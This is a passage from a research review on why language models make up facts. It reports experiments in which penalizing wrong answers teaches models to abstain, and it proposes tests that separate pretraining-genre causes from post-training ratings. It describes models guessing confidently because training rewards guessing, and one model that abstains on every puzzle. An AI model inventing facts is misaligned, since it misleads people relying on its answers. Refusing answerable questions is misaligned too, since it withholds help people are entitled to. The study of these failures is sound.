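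If post-training makes a model worse at recalling a fact but no more likely to say "I don't know", the model will guess more often. The effect could be largest for exact figures and dates, which formal documents often require. In the full task, the base model's advantage was largest for areas and stadium capacities and almost zero for the names of neighboring countries.

### Training models to hold back

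If training rewards encourage guessing, penalizing wrong answers during training should reduce it. Mohamadi and colleagues, who found that stating penalties in the prompt mostly did not change frontier models' answers, tested this too. They trained separate copies of a small Qwen model on logic puzzles, with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 points for a wrong answer.

With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, 2 or 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong. It abstained on 5% to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% to 95% of the harder ones, so it had learned to tell the two kinds apart. The copy with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles for a time, then started answering most of them again. With a penalty of 20, the model abstained on everything.

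A larger Qwen model gave similar results on difficult math problems. Without a penalty, it got 88.6% right and 11.4% wrong. Training with a penalty of 1 cut wrong answers to 6.25% and reduced right answers by only one percentage point. With a penalty of 10, wrong answers fell to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34.39% of the problems. Compared with training without a penalty, it lost about three right answers for each wrong one it avoided. The method also worked on medical exam questions, including a set not used in training.

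Each of these models learned one level of caution. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated, it became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose. A model trained this way may make up less in every setting without becoming more careful when the setting is serious.

Moon had similar trouble training a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, to follow the thresholds that Kalai and colleagues propose. After training with thresholds of 50% and 90%, the model answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at a new threshold of 30%, where it should have answered more. After training with four thresholds, the model did answer more questions at lower thresholds. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made both versions answer at least 93% of the questions at a threshold of 75%, where the first version had previously answered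 1%. If such a small change can undo the training, a model that learned to abstain on trivia might not abstain when writing a hospital note.

Changing the training objective can also reduce overconfidence without teaching the model to decline to answer. Preference training normally widens the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. When Huang and colleagues limited that gap for Mistral 7B, confident errors fell by up to 35.3% compared with ordinary preference training.

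These successes don't prove that post-training caused the habit. Penalties would discourage guessing whether the model had learned it from ratings or from millions of documents with no blanks. Post-training comes last, so developers can use it to correct problems from any earlier stage. Finding that base models already make things up wouldn't rule out a role for post-training either, because it could still make the habit worse.

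### Where the two explanations disagree

To separate the explanations, researchers need to compare how often models invent things in casual and formal text, both before and after post-training. The base model is the most important test because it hasn't been trained on ratings or test scores. If the habit comes from the genres in its training text, the base model should already invent a missing citation more often in a legal brief than in a casual message.

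| Test | If the gap comes from pretraining text | If the gap comes from ratings and test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Base model completing a brief and a casual message | More inventions in the brief | About the same in both |
| The same model after ordinary post-training | A gap like the base model's | A new or wider gap |
| Formal brief about the rules of a board game | Many inventions, because briefs need citations | Fewer, if raters can easily check the rules |
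| Casual message about an obscure drug dose | Fewer, because casual writers leave doses out | More, if raters can't check the dose |

The last two rows separate the form of the text from how easily a rater can check it. The two are usually correlated in real legal and medical work.

Looking only at the finished assistant could be misleading about what post-training did. Suppose the assistant invents a citation in 30% of briefs and 5% of casual messages. If the base model's rates were 50% and 25%, the 25-point gap already existed, and post-training lowered both rates by 20 points. If the base model's rates were both 30%, post-training created the gap by reducing inventions only in casual messages, perhaps because most of the training examples were casual.

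Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 would suit this test because copies from different training stages are public. Researchers would have to give the base model text to complete, and give the later versions both that text and a normal chat request, since the chat format alone can change confidence. They would also have to show the model that it may leave a blank. Khalil and Mourad did this by writing "none" in about a third of their examples for questions that can have no answer. Their system correctly returned nothing for 89% of the cases with no answer, though it also discarded answers that the model didn't repeat often enough. Researchers could put the same "none" entries in a casual list and a legal one, and see whether a base model still fills more of the blanks in the legal one.
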